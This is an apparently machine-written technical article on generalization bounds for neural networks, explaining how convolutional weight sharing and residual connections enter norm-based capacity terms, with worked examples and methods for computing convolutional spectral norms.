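# Generalization bounds for convolutional and residual networks: how weight sharing and skip connections enter the capacity term

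## What a generalization bound measures, and the standard bound for a plain network

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. The theory goes back to the 1970s but drew new attention from about 2017, because the older bounds could not explain the performance of deep neural networks. These networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples and can fit even randomly assigned labels, yet they still classify new images well. Most of the recent theorems were first proved for fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Many image networks have a different structure. A convolutional network applies the same small array of weights at every position of the image, and a residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. Both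 features change the quantities on which a generalization bound depends.

### The gap and the class of functions

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its generalization gap is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 0.16% of the training images and had a gap of 7.5 percentage points. A 110-layer version with six times as many weights had a gap of 5.8 points, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to the gap.

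The gap is easy to bound for a network fixed before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 95% over the random choice of n training examples, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most √(ln 20/(2n)). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about half a percentage point. This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks a network that does well on these particular images. The usual remedy is to prove a bound that holds at once for every function training could have returned. These functions form the hypothesis class, for instance all networks of one architecture whose weights stay below some size. For a class of N functions, the bound becomes √((ln N + ln 20)/(2n)), which is still only 1.3 points for a million functions and the same 50,000 images.

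The capacity term, here ln N, is the part of the limit that grows with the richness of the class. A class of neural networks contains infinitely many functions, so another measure of richness has to replace ln N.

### Margins, random signs and covers

The error rate is awkward to work with because a tiny change in a score can flip a prediction. The proofs therefore use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives cat, dog and ship the scores 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, its margin is 0.8 when the picture shows a cat and −0.8 when it shows a ship. The ramp loss is 1 for a negative margin, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen threshold γ, and stays 0 above γ. With γ = 1, the cat picture has a ramp loss of 0.2. The average ramp loss is at least the error rate, and on the training data it is no more than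 the share of examples with a margin of at most γ.

Rademacher complexity replaces the count of functions. Assign to each training example a random sign, plus or minus, and ask how well the best function in the class can match the signs:

complexity = average over the signs εᵢ of the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) over all h in the class.

A class with two functions, one that always returns +1 and one that always returns −1, has complexity 1/2 on two training examples. Half the time the two random signs agree and one function matches both, scoring 1; otherwise both functions score 0. With four examples the complexity is 3/8, and it keeps shrinking as examples are added, because neither constant function is likely to match a long random pattern well.

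The link to new data is a standard lemma, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, took as their starting point. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

error on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.8 percentage points, so the bound depends almost entirely on the complexity. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones as its losses, the complexity is 1/2. The bound adds twice the complexity, so it exceeds 100% and is vacuous. This happens for networks of ordinary size with no limit on their weights, since they can fit any labels. A useful bound needs a smaller class, and the standard way to shrink the class is to limit the weights.

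To compute the complexity of an infinite class, we replace it with a finite set of representatives. The covering number at radius ε is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within distance ε of one of them. The distance between two functions is the square root of the summed squared differences of their outputs on the training inputs. For example, if the class consists of the functions x ↦ ax with a between −1 and 1, and the only training input is x = 1, then ten functions (a = −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9) cover the class at radius 0.1. A grid over D such weights has 10^D points, so the logarithm of the number of points grows in proportion to D.

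An inequality known as Dudley's integral converts covering numbers into Rademacher complexity. For a class with values between 0 and 1, in the form that Bartlett and colleagues use,

complexity ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) × (integral from α to √n of √(ln N(ε)) dε), for any α > 0,

where N(ε) is the covering number. The proof approximates each function first by a very coarse cover, then by one of half the radius, then half again. The cost of each step is the distance moved times the square root of the logarithm of the number of representatives. Many bounds for neural networks have ln N(ε) ≤ R/ε² for some number R. The choice α = 1/n then gives a complexity of about 18 √R ln(n)/n. The whole argument is a chain: a covering number goes into Dudley's integral, the integral limits the Rademacher complexity, and the complexity limits the error on new data.

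### Layers and their norms

One layer of a plain network computes σ(Ax), where A is a matrix of weights and σ is a fixed function. The most common σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. This constant is 1 for the ReLU. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each region of an image. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if the regions do not overlap and at most √m if each value belongs to at most m regions.

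The Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Ax is the spectral norm of A, its largest singular value. For example, let A be the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49, and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 9.49/1.41 ≈ 6.71. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √50 ≈ 7.07 here. A (2,1) norm splits the entries into groups and adds the Euclidean norms of the groups, which gives 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40 if the groups are rows and 5 + 5 = 10 if they are columns. Bartlett and colleagues use the rows, so each group holds the weights that feed one output unit. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which never exceeds either (2,1) norm.

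A convolutional layer is also a linear map followed by a fixed function, but a small kernel K determines the large matrix. Suppose that the input has c channels (a colour photograph has three), each a d by d grid of numbers, and that the output has the same shape. Output channel i at position p is then

Σⱼ Σ_q K(i, j, q) · x(j, p + q),

where j runs over the input channels and q over the k by k offsets around the position. The weights K(i, ·, ·) that produce output channel i form a filter. The matrix op(K) performs the whole operation and repeats each weight once per position. With k = 3, c = 64 and d = 32, the kernel has 36,864 weights, while op(K) has about 4.3 billion entries, of which some 38 million are copies of those weights and the rest are zero.

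A residual block computes x + h(x). The residual branch h is typically two convolutional layers, h(x) = op(K₂) σ(op(K₁) x), and the skip connection is the path that carries x past them. In a plain network, the same two layers would return only h(x).

### The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky

Their 2017 theorem concerns plain networks, meaning compositions of L layers, each a matrix Aᵢ followed by a fixed σᵢ with σᵢ(0) = 0. Let sᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of layer i, which for ReLU layers is at most the spectral norm of Aᵢ. Let Mᵢ be reference weights, any matrix chosen before seeing the data, and let bᵢ be the (2,1) norm of Aᵢ − Mᵢ with the rows as groups. Let B be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. Up to constants, logarithms and the small confidence term, with high probability every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

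error on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + B × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (γ√n).

Because √n is in the denominator, halving the capacity term takes four times as much data. B sets the scale of the inputs, and γ sets the scale of the scores.

The product of the Lipschitz constants limits how strongly the whole network can react to a change in its input. The bound needs this product as well as the margin γ, because multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten multiplies every score, and so every margin, by ten without changing any prediction. Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that rescaling the weights could therefore make a bound that divided by γ alone as small as one liked. The product grows by the same factor of ten, so its ratio to the margin stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues saw the need for this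 normalization in an experiment with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained once on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and once on random labels. The raw margins of the two networks had similar distributions, but after division by the norm factors of the bound, the margins on random labels were clearly smaller.

The product is also the main problem, because it can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with s = 1.1 contribute a factor of 6.7, and twenty layers with s = 2 contribute a factor of about a million.

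The last factor measures how far each layer is from its reference weights, relative to the layer's size. For the 2 by 2 matrix above and Mᵢ = 0, the ratio b/s is 9.40/6.71 = 1.40. With the identity matrix as reference, it drops to 1.14. A layer that equals its reference adds nothing to this factor. Bartlett and colleagues suggest Mᵢ = 0 for AlexNet and the identity for residual networks, so that the bound grows as the layers move away from the identity map. The theorem covers only compositions of layers, so using the identity as reference works for a skip connection around a single matrix but not for one around a branch containing a ReLU.

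If all L ratios equal r, the factor is r × L^(3/2). When the reference weights are zero, every ratio is at least 1, so the factor is at least L^(3/2) even if the product of the Lipschitz constants is 1.

The bound also has large constants. In the version with norm limits fixed in advance, the capacity term includes the factor 72 × ln(n) × ln(2 × width), where n is the number of training examples and width is the largest dimension of any layer. For 50,000 examples and a width of 1,000, this factor is about 5,900, not counting the norms. In practice the bound is usually vacuous. Li and Xu computed values of at least 10^15 for fully connected networks whose measured generalization gap was about 0.02.

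Newer bounds for fully connected networks address the norm factors by using the low rank that trained networks tend to have. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) proved a bound that needs on the order of width × r × L² examples when the weight matrices have rank close to r. Li and Xu replaced the product of norms with the number of directions that the data effectively occupy at each layer. Their quantity was about 5 × 10^7 on the same networks, but computing it from the training sample alone depends on a condition that they leave as an open problem.

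### Why the errors of the layers multiply

The formula's form comes from building a cover for the whole network out of covers for its layers. Zᵢ is the matrix of layer i's outputs on all n training inputs, and Z₀ is the matrix of the inputs themselves. We use the Frobenius norm for these matrices, so ‖Z₀‖ = B√n.

Start with one layer and hold its input Z fixed. The matrices A − M whose (2,1) norm is at most b all lie within weighted averages of a limited number of simple matrices, each with a single non-zero entry. There are two of these per entry, one for each sign, hence at most 2 × width² in total. A lemma due to Maurey shows that the average of only m of them, repeats allowed, comes within b‖Z‖/√m of the desired output. Reaching a radius ε takes m = b²‖Z‖²/ε² picks, and m picks from a list of 2 × width² can turn out in at most (2 × width²)^m ways. Therefore

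ln N(ε) ≤ (b²‖Z‖²/ε²) × ln(2 × width²), up to rounding.

The number of entries appears only inside the logarithm. This is what distinguishes a norm-based bound from one that counts parameters.

Now stack the layers. Suppose that a representative Ẑᵢ₋₁ approximates the true input Zᵢ₋₁ of layer i, and that the cover of layer i adds an error of εᵢ. For ReLU layers the new error satisfies

‖Zᵢ − Ẑᵢ‖ ≤ sᵢ ‖Zᵢ₋₁ − Ẑᵢ₋₁‖ + εᵢ.

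Later layers can stretch an error introduced in layer i, so the error εᵢ reaches the output multiplied by up to sᵢ₊₁ × … × s_L. The errors from different layers add up. Each representative of the layers below needs its own cover of layer i, so the numbers of representatives multiply and their logarithms add. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) state the same rule for composing any two classes of functions in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*. If the outer functions have Lipschitz constant c, a cover of the inner class with radius ε and a cover of the outer class with radius ε′ combine into a cover of radius ε′ + cε.

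The data grow or shrink on the way up as well: ‖Zᵢ₋₁‖ ≤ ‖Z₀‖ × s₁ × … × sᵢ₋₁.

It remains to divide the total error ε among the layers. Give layer i the share αᵢ, with the shares adding to 1, by setting εᵢ = αᵢε/(sᵢ₊₁ × … × s_L). Its contribution to the logarithm is then

bᵢ² × ‖Z₀‖² × (all s² below layer i) × (all s² above layer i) / (αᵢ²ε²),

times the logarithm of the size of the list. The only constant missing from the full product is sᵢ itself. Multiplying and dividing by sᵢ² therefore leaves the square of the whole product, common to all layers, times (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ². The sum over the layers is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and its minimum is (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))³. This is where the odd exponents come from. The result has the form R/ε², so Dudley's integral takes its square root and the power 3 becomes 3/2. The factor 1/γ enters at the last step, because the ramp loss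 of the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/γ. Finally, Bartlett and colleagues apply the argument to a fine grid of possible norm limits at once, so that the theorem holds for whatever network training returns.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks with a given product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that product. Any upper bound on this complexity must therefore grow at least that fast. Their lower bound does not include the factor with the ratios b/s, so it leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

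### Counting parameters, and peeling off layers

The older approach ignores the size of the weights. A class of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules "yes if x > t" on the number line shatter any single point but no pair, since none of them labels the left point yes and the right point no. Their VC dimension is 1, the same as their number of parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order √(VC dimension/n).

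*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is at most of order W L log W, and gives networks for which it reaches order W L log(W/L). The paper's definition of a network gives every connection its own weight and allows connections that skip layers, which count like any others. The bound depends only on W and L, with no product of norms, so rescaling the weights leaves it unchanged, but it is also the same for a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. For the 20-layer residual network above, which has 269,000 weights, W L log W is about 67 million, while the training set has 50,000 images.

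A second family of norm-based bounds avoids covers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, considered networks with a single output in which the matrix of layer i has Frobenius norm at most Fᵢ, and proved that

Rademacher complexity ≤ B × (√(2 ln(2) L) + 1) × F₁ × F₂ × … × F_L / √n,

where B is now an upper limit on the length of every input. The method is to peel off the outermost layer, pay a factor Fᵢ for its weights and a factor 2 for its activation function, and repeat with the remaining layers. Done directly, this leads to the factor 2^L of an earlier bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro from 2015. Golowich and colleagues applied the peeling to the exponential of the complexity and took the logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into L ln 2, and a suitable choice of scale reduces that to the order of √L. For 20 layers the factor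 falls from about a million to 6.3.

The explicit depth factor is thus √L here, compared with at least L^(3/2) in the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky with zero reference weights. But the Frobenius norms offset much of this improvement. A matrix of rank r whose non-zero singular values all equal 1 has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm √r. For a stack of L such matrices, the product of spectral norms is 1, while the Frobenius bound requires on the order of r^L examples, as Ledent and colleagues note.

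Golowich and colleagues showed that limiting only the spectral norms is not enough for a bound independent of the network's size, because the complexity can then grow with the square root of the width. Spectral norms therefore cannot simply replace the norms in the √L bound without adding a dependence on width. Peeling also requires an activation function that acts on each number separately, which excludes max-pooling, and its norms measure distance from zero rather than from reference weights.

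Two later results weaken the dependence on depth and on the Frobenius norm. Sellke's *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the peeling argument so that the explicit √L often disappears. Magen and Shamir's *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a size-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. However, in the class on which this result is built, the required number of examples grows exponentially with the norm limit.

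### Where architecture can enter

The cover of a whole network is the most convenient starting point for convolutional and residual networks because each layer's contribution to it has three parts, and the architecture can change any of them.

One is the covering number of the layer itself, which depends on b and the logarithm of the number of entries. When the theorem for plain networks is applied to a convolutional layer, the matrix A is op(K). *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) points out that b then counts the weights of each filter once for every position at which the layer applies it. A cover built from the kernel can avoid this repetition.

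The plain bound also uses the norm of the entire input to the layer, although a convolutional unit receives only a k by k patch of it.

The third is the Lipschitz constant of the layers above, which limits how much an error made in this layer can grow before it reaches the output. In a plain network, that constant is at most a product of spectral norms. In a residual network, an error in x reaches the next block both unchanged through the skip connection and transformed through h, and the two add.

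## The norms of a convolutional layer

In the plain bound, the repeated weights in op(K) make a layer's distance b from the reference weights grow with the size of the image, while its Lipschitz constant s hardly changes.

### Repeated weights

Take a signal of length 4 and a kernel with three weights u, v and w. Each output is u times the left neighbour, plus v times the entry itself, plus w times the right neighbour. The entries at the two ends lack a neighbour, so the layer has to supply one. Circular padding takes it from the opposite end of the signal, and zero padding uses a zero. The two matrices are

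```
circular padding      zero padding

v  w  0  u            v  w  0  0
u  v  w  0            u  v  w  0
0  u  v  w            0  u  v  w
w  0  u  v            0  0  u  v
```

Under circular padding, each weight appears four times, once per position. For the weights (1, 2, 1), the Frobenius norm of the kernel is √6 ≈ 2.45, and that of the circular matrix is √(4 × 6) ≈ 4.90. Zero padding removes two of the twelve copies, which reduces the matrix norm to √22 ≈ 4.69.

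A d by d feature map has d² positions, so op(K) contains d² copies of each weight. The sum of its squared entries is d² times that of K, and its Frobenius norm is d times that of K. This is exact for circular padding and a slight overestimate for zero padding. The calculations below assume circular padding.

In the plain bound, the (2,1) norm of op(K) is the sum of the Euclidean norms of its rows. The row for output channel i at any position contains the entries of filter i and zeros elsewhere, so its Euclidean norm is fᵢ, the norm of that filter. Each output channel has d² such rows, so the (2,1) norm of op(K) is d² × Σᵢ fᵢ.

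For the kernel itself, Graf and colleagues use smaller groups. Each group holds the c weights that connect one output channel, at one offset, to all the input channels. A filter consists of k² of these groups, and fᵢ is the square root of the sum of their squared norms. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, k² numbers add up to at most k times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the group norms of filter i add up to at most k × fᵢ. It follows that

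(2,1) norm of op(K) ≥ (d²/k) × (2,1) norm of K.

The two sides are equal if every offset of a filter has the same norm. If each filter has weights at only one offset, the factor is d² instead of d²/k. Subtracting reference weights K₀, such as the initial weights, does not reduce the factor, because op(K) − op(K₀) = op(K − K₀).

### A worked example

Let d = 32, k = 3 and c = 64, and let every entry of K equal 1/9. Each output is then the average of a 3 by 3 patch in each input channel, summed over the 64 channels.

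The kernel's 36,864 weights give it a Frobenius norm of √36,864/9 ≈ 21.3, and that of op(K) is 32 times as large, 683. The kernel's (2,1) norm is 512, because its weights form 64 × 9 = 576 groups of 64 and each group has norm 8/9. The (2,1) norm of op(K) is about 175,000, because the matrix has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 rows, each with 576 non-zero entries and norm 24/9.

The spectral norm of op(K) is 64. An input that equals 1 everywhere gives an output of 64 everywhere, because each patch average is 1 and the layer sums over 64 channels. The Fourier calculation below shows that no input's norm grows by a larger factor.

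| | Kernel K | Matrix op(K) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 21.3 | 683 | d = 32 |
| (2,1) norm | 512 | about 175,000 | d²/k ≈ 341 |
| Spectral norm | 21.3 (K reshaped to 64 by 576) | 64 | k = 3 |

A dense layer between the same two feature maps would have a separate weight for each of the 4.3 billion entries of op(K). That is 116,508 times as many weights as the kernel has, a ratio of d⁴/k², which is the square of d²/k. The capacity term is proportional to b/√n, so if applying the plain theorem to op(K) makes b 341 times larger in every layer, the bound needs 116,508 times as many training examples to reach the same value. This is the same factor by which weight sharing reduces the number of weights.

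The value of b also grows with the resolution. On a 224 by 224 feature map, the same kernel computes the same local averages and its spectral norm is still 64, but b rises from 175,000 to 8.6 million.

Bounds that multiply Frobenius norms are inflated more, since the factor d enters once per layer. The kernel that copies each of the 64 channels has Frobenius norm 8, while op(K) is the identity matrix with 65,536 rows and has Frobenius norm 256. Twenty such layers return any non-negative input unchanged, yet they contribute a factor of 256²⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁸ to the bound of Golowich and colleagues, of which 32²⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ comes from repeating the weights. Bounds made for convolutional networks avoid the inflation by counting the distinct parameters or by using the norm of each filter once.

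### Why the spectral norm hardly grows

The spectral norm is the largest ratio of output length to input length, and a larger image makes both longer. Extra stretching comes only from the overlap between patches, which depends only on k.

To see this, reshape the kernel into a matrix R with c rows and ck² columns, so that the output at position p is R times the patch of the input around p. The squared length of the output is the sum over p of ‖R × patch(p)‖², which is at most ‖R‖² times the sum of the squared patch lengths, where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of R. Each input position lies in at most k² patches, so that last sum is at most k²‖x‖². In the other direction, an input that is zero outside a single patch already reaches the stretch of R at one output position. Together,

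‖R‖ ≤ ‖op(K)‖ ≤ k‖R‖,

whatever the size of the image. In the worked example, ‖R‖ is 21.3 and the spectral norm of 64 is at the upper limit. A constant image reaches it because all nine patches that contain a given pixel respond in the same direction.

Early work on regularization used ‖R‖ in place of the layer's spectral norm. The inequality shows that for 3 by 3 kernels ‖R‖ can be too small by a factor of three per layer, and this error becomes large when the norms are multiplied over many layers.

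### The exact value from the Fourier transform

Under circular padding, a convolution treats every position alike, and this makes its singular values easy to find. Feed the wave e^(iθp) into the one-dimensional layer with weights u, v and w, where p is the position and the frequency θ is a multiple of 2π/d. The output at p is

u e^(iθ(p−1)) + v e^(iθp) + w e^(iθ(p+1)) = (u e^(−iθ) + v + w e^(iθ)) × e^(iθp).

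The output is the same wave multiplied by a number that depends on θ. For the weights (1, 2, 1), that number is 2 + 2 cos θ, which takes the values 4, 2, 0 and 2 for d = 4. The four waves are orthogonal, so the singular values of the 4 by 4 matrix are 4, 2, 2 and 0. Their squares add to 24, the squared Frobenius norm found above.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, extended this calculation to two-dimensional layers with many channels. Their method has three steps:

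1. For each pair of an output channel i and an input channel j, pad the k by k array of weights K(i, j, ·) with zeros to size d by d and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform. This gives one number per frequency.
2. For each of the d² frequencies θ, collect these numbers into a c by c matrix P(θ), which equals the sum over the offsets q of K(·, ·, q) × e^(iθ·q).
3. Compute the singular values of every P(θ). Together they are exactly the singular values of op(K), and the largest is its spectral norm.

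The method works because the layer maps a wave of frequency θ with channel amplitudes a = (a₁, …, a_c) to the same wave with amplitudes P(θ)a. Different frequencies never mix, so op(K) splits into d² small matrices, one per frequency, that we can analyze separately.

In the worked example, the layer splits into 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64. At frequency zero, the weights at the nine offsets add up to 1 for each pair of channels, so P(0) is the 64 by 64 matrix of ones, whose spectral norm is 64. At any other frequency (θ₁, θ₂), the matrix is P(0) multiplied by (1 + 2 cos θ₁)(1 + 2 cos θ₂)/9, which is at most 1 in absolute value.

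Computing the singular values of op(K) directly takes on the order of d⁶c³ operations, while the Fourier method takes on the order of d²c²(c + log d). For the example, the Fourier method takes about a million times fewer operations, ignoring constants. Sedghi and colleagues wrote the whole algorithm in two lines of NumPy and checked it against the full matrix on small layers. In an official pretrained residual network, they found that the layers closest to the input had the largest spectral norms and that most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more.

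Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, removed the logarithm by computing each P(θ) directly as a sum of k² terms. On layers with 16 channels, their version was slower than the Fourier transform for feature maps of size 4 and 8 and faster from size 16 up. The gain is modest at ordinary sizes. At d = 256 their version took 2.30 seconds and the Fourier transform took 2.51, while at d = 16,384 their version was 1.44 times as fast.

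For each frequency θ, the matrix P(θ) depends only on the kernel. The image size d determines only the grid of frequencies at which the layer uses P(θ). This grid becomes finer as d grows, so the layer's spectral norm approaches the maximum of ‖P(θ)‖ over all frequencies.

In *Muon-C*, Qing and Li (2026) used this property to design an optimizer. The optimizer Muon limits the spectral norm of each weight update, and for convolutions people usually apply the limit to the reshaped matrix R. Qing and Li apply it to P(θ) instead, at only k by k frequencies, which are enough to recover the kernel exactly. For 3 by 3 kernels, they prove that a step achieves at least 9/25 of the best possible first-order improvement under a limit on the norm at all frequencies, compared with a guarantee of 1/3 for steps based on R. Their experiments measure training speed and the quality of the results, so they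 do not show whether the change affects the generalization gap.

### Zero padding and stride

Most convolutional networks pad with zeros, which makes the Fourier method inexact because the layer changes the shape of a wave at the edges of the image. For the weights (1, 2, 1) and d = 4, the spectral norm is 3.62 with zero padding and 4 with circular padding. For d = 32, it is 3.99 with zero padding. Van Betteray and colleagues compared all the singular values of layers with 16 channels for d = 4, 8 and 32, and also found that the two kinds of padding differed clearly on the smallest maps and less as the maps grew.

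Convolution with zero padding is equivalent to placing the image in a larger field of zeros, applying the convolution with circular padding there, and cropping the result to the original area. Neither the placing nor the cropping increases a vector's norm, so the spectral norm with zero padding is at most the maximum of ‖P(θ)‖ over all frequencies. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, approximated the individual singular values for zero padding by adjusting those of the circular layer.

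The circular value at the layer's own image size is not a strict upper bound on the norm with zero padding, since the maximum over all frequencies can lie between two grid points. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) lists both values for the 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. In one layer, the circular value is 4.39 and the estimate for zero padding is 4.41. The difference is at most 0.1 in every layer. A follow-up paper, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024), derives a correction factor that turns an upper bound for circular padding into one for zero padding. The factor approaches 1 as the feature map becomes large compared with the kernel.

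Many networks also use a stride, so the layer computes its output only at every second position (or third, and so on). This deletes rows from op(K), which can never increase the spectral norm. With stride 2, the circular matrix for (1, 2, 1) keeps the rows (2, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1), and its spectral norm falls from 4 to √8 ≈ 2.83. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the same argument to estimate the norms of strided layers.

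The first layer of ResNet18 has a spectral norm of 15.91 if one ignores its stride of 2. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, report 8.2 with the stride included. Including the stride also lowers the norms of three later layers with 3 by 3 kernels and stride 2, from 4.71 to 2.8, from 7.39 to 3.95 and from 9.99 to 5.53. Ignoring the stride in these four layers would make a product of spectral norms about 11 times too large.

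In 2021, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that no practical algorithm was known for computing all the singular values of a strided convolution. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022) extended the Fourier formula to any stride in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. For stride 2, they cut the input into tiles of 2 by 2 pixels and treat the four pixels of each tile as separate channels. The result is an ordinary convolution with four times as many input channels on a map of half the width, so the three steps above apply.

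### Power iteration and upper bounds

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of op(K) for any padding and stride without building the matrix. It starts with a random input, then repeatedly applies the convolution, applies the transposed convolution (whose matrix is the transpose of op(K)), and rescales the result to length 1. Each round strengthens the most stretched direction relative to the others, so the factor by which op(K) stretches the current input approaches the spectral norm. For the zero-padded matrix with weights (1, 2, 1) and a constant starting signal, the first three factors are 3.536, 3.616 and 3.618, and the exact value is 3.618.

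The method converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. Delattre and colleagues (2023) tested it on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000. On average, its estimate was 3.3% too low after 10 iterations and 0.14% too low after 100, and it needed more than 2,000 to converge fully.

The estimate is too low because no input can be stretched by more than the spectral norm. A generalization bound needs an upper limit on s. If the estimate were 3.3% too low in each of 20 layers, the computed product of spectral norms would be about half its true value, and the resulting number would no longer be a proved bound. Nevertheless, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) names power iteration and the Fourier method as the two most widely used estimators, and runs power iteration for only five steps.

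Gram iteration, the method that Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the fact that the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Replacing a matrix G by GᵀG squares all its singular values. After t − 1 such replacements, the Frobenius norm of the result, raised to the power 2^(1−t), equals

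(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of G, σ₂ the next, and so on. The largest term soon dominates the sum. For the singular values 4, 2, 2 and 0, the formula gives 4.90 for t = 1, 4.12 for t = 2 and 4.004 for t = 3. Every one of these numbers is a valid upper limit, so one can stop at any point.

For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply the iteration to all the matrices P(θ) in parallel and take the largest result. On the random matrices, 10 iterations gave an estimate less than 0.001% too high in 1.8 milliseconds, while 100 rounds of power iteration took 10 milliseconds. On ResNet18, the results agreed with the Fourier method to within 0.01 in each layer. Computing a Lipschitz bound for the whole network took 0.04 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for the Fourier method with full singular value decompositions. The guarantee holds only for circular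 padding.

Delattre and colleagues (2024) handle zero padding by convolving the kernel with itself instead of multiplying matrices. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), this gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), whose absolute values add up to 16. The square root, 4, is an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm for every image size, which is why it is larger than the exact value of 3.62 for d = 4.

Other upper bounds use only the kernel, so they don't depend on image size. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, reshape the kernel into a matrix in four different ways, one of which is R, and multiply the smallest of the four spectral norms by k. Grishina and colleagues instead treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and define its norm as the largest value it can produce when combined with four unit vectors, one each for the output channels, input channels, rows and columns. They prove that k times this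 norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of op(K), that it exceeds the spectral norm by a factor of at most k, and that it is never worse than Singla and Feizi's bound.

For random 3 by 3 kernels, the bound of Grishina and colleagues was 1% to 4% too high, while Singla and Feizi's was 65% to 73% too high. On ResNet18, the bound of Grishina and colleagues was at most 1.43 times the exact value in all layers but the first. They compute it by searching for the best four vectors with a variant of power iteration. The search can stop at a value below the true maximum, so they advise restarting it several times.

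Small errors in the bounds for individual layers become large errors in the bound for a whole network. Delattre and colleagues (2023) bounded the Lipschitz constant of ResNet18 with each method and divided each bound by the value from 100 rounds of power iteration with zero padding. The ratio was 1.47 for both Gram iteration and the Fourier method, and 88 for the bound of Singla and Feizi. A capacity term that contains this Lipschitz constant would be too large by the same factors.

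Another approach is to build layers whose spectral norm is at most 1 by construction, so the norm does not have to be estimated. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs, developed mainly to make classifiers robust to small changes in the input. With these layers, the product of the Lipschitz constants in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is at most 1. The factor with the ratios b/s remains, so repeated weights still increase the bound.

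### Clipping the singular values during training

Sedghi and colleagues also used their method to limit the spectral norm during training. To clip a layer at a level τ, they replace every singular value of every P(θ) that exceeds τ with τ and transform back. The result is again a convolution, and it is the closest matrix to op(K) in Frobenius norm among all those with spectral norm at most τ. Its kernel may cover the whole d by d map, however, so they set all weights outside the original k by k window to zero, which can raise the norm above τ again. Alternating the two steps would lead to a k by k kernel whose layer has spectral norm at most τ, but they found that a single round often came close enough, and they ran one every 100 training steps.

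They tested clipping the layers' norms on a 32-layer residual network with 2.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 250 passes through the training data. The test error was 6.2% without clipping, 5.3% with clipping at 0.5, and 5.5% with clipping at 1.0. Clipping at 2.5 or 3.0 had little effect, because the layers' norms were already between 2.5 and 2.8. Clipping at 0.1 raised the error only to 6.7%, which surprised them.

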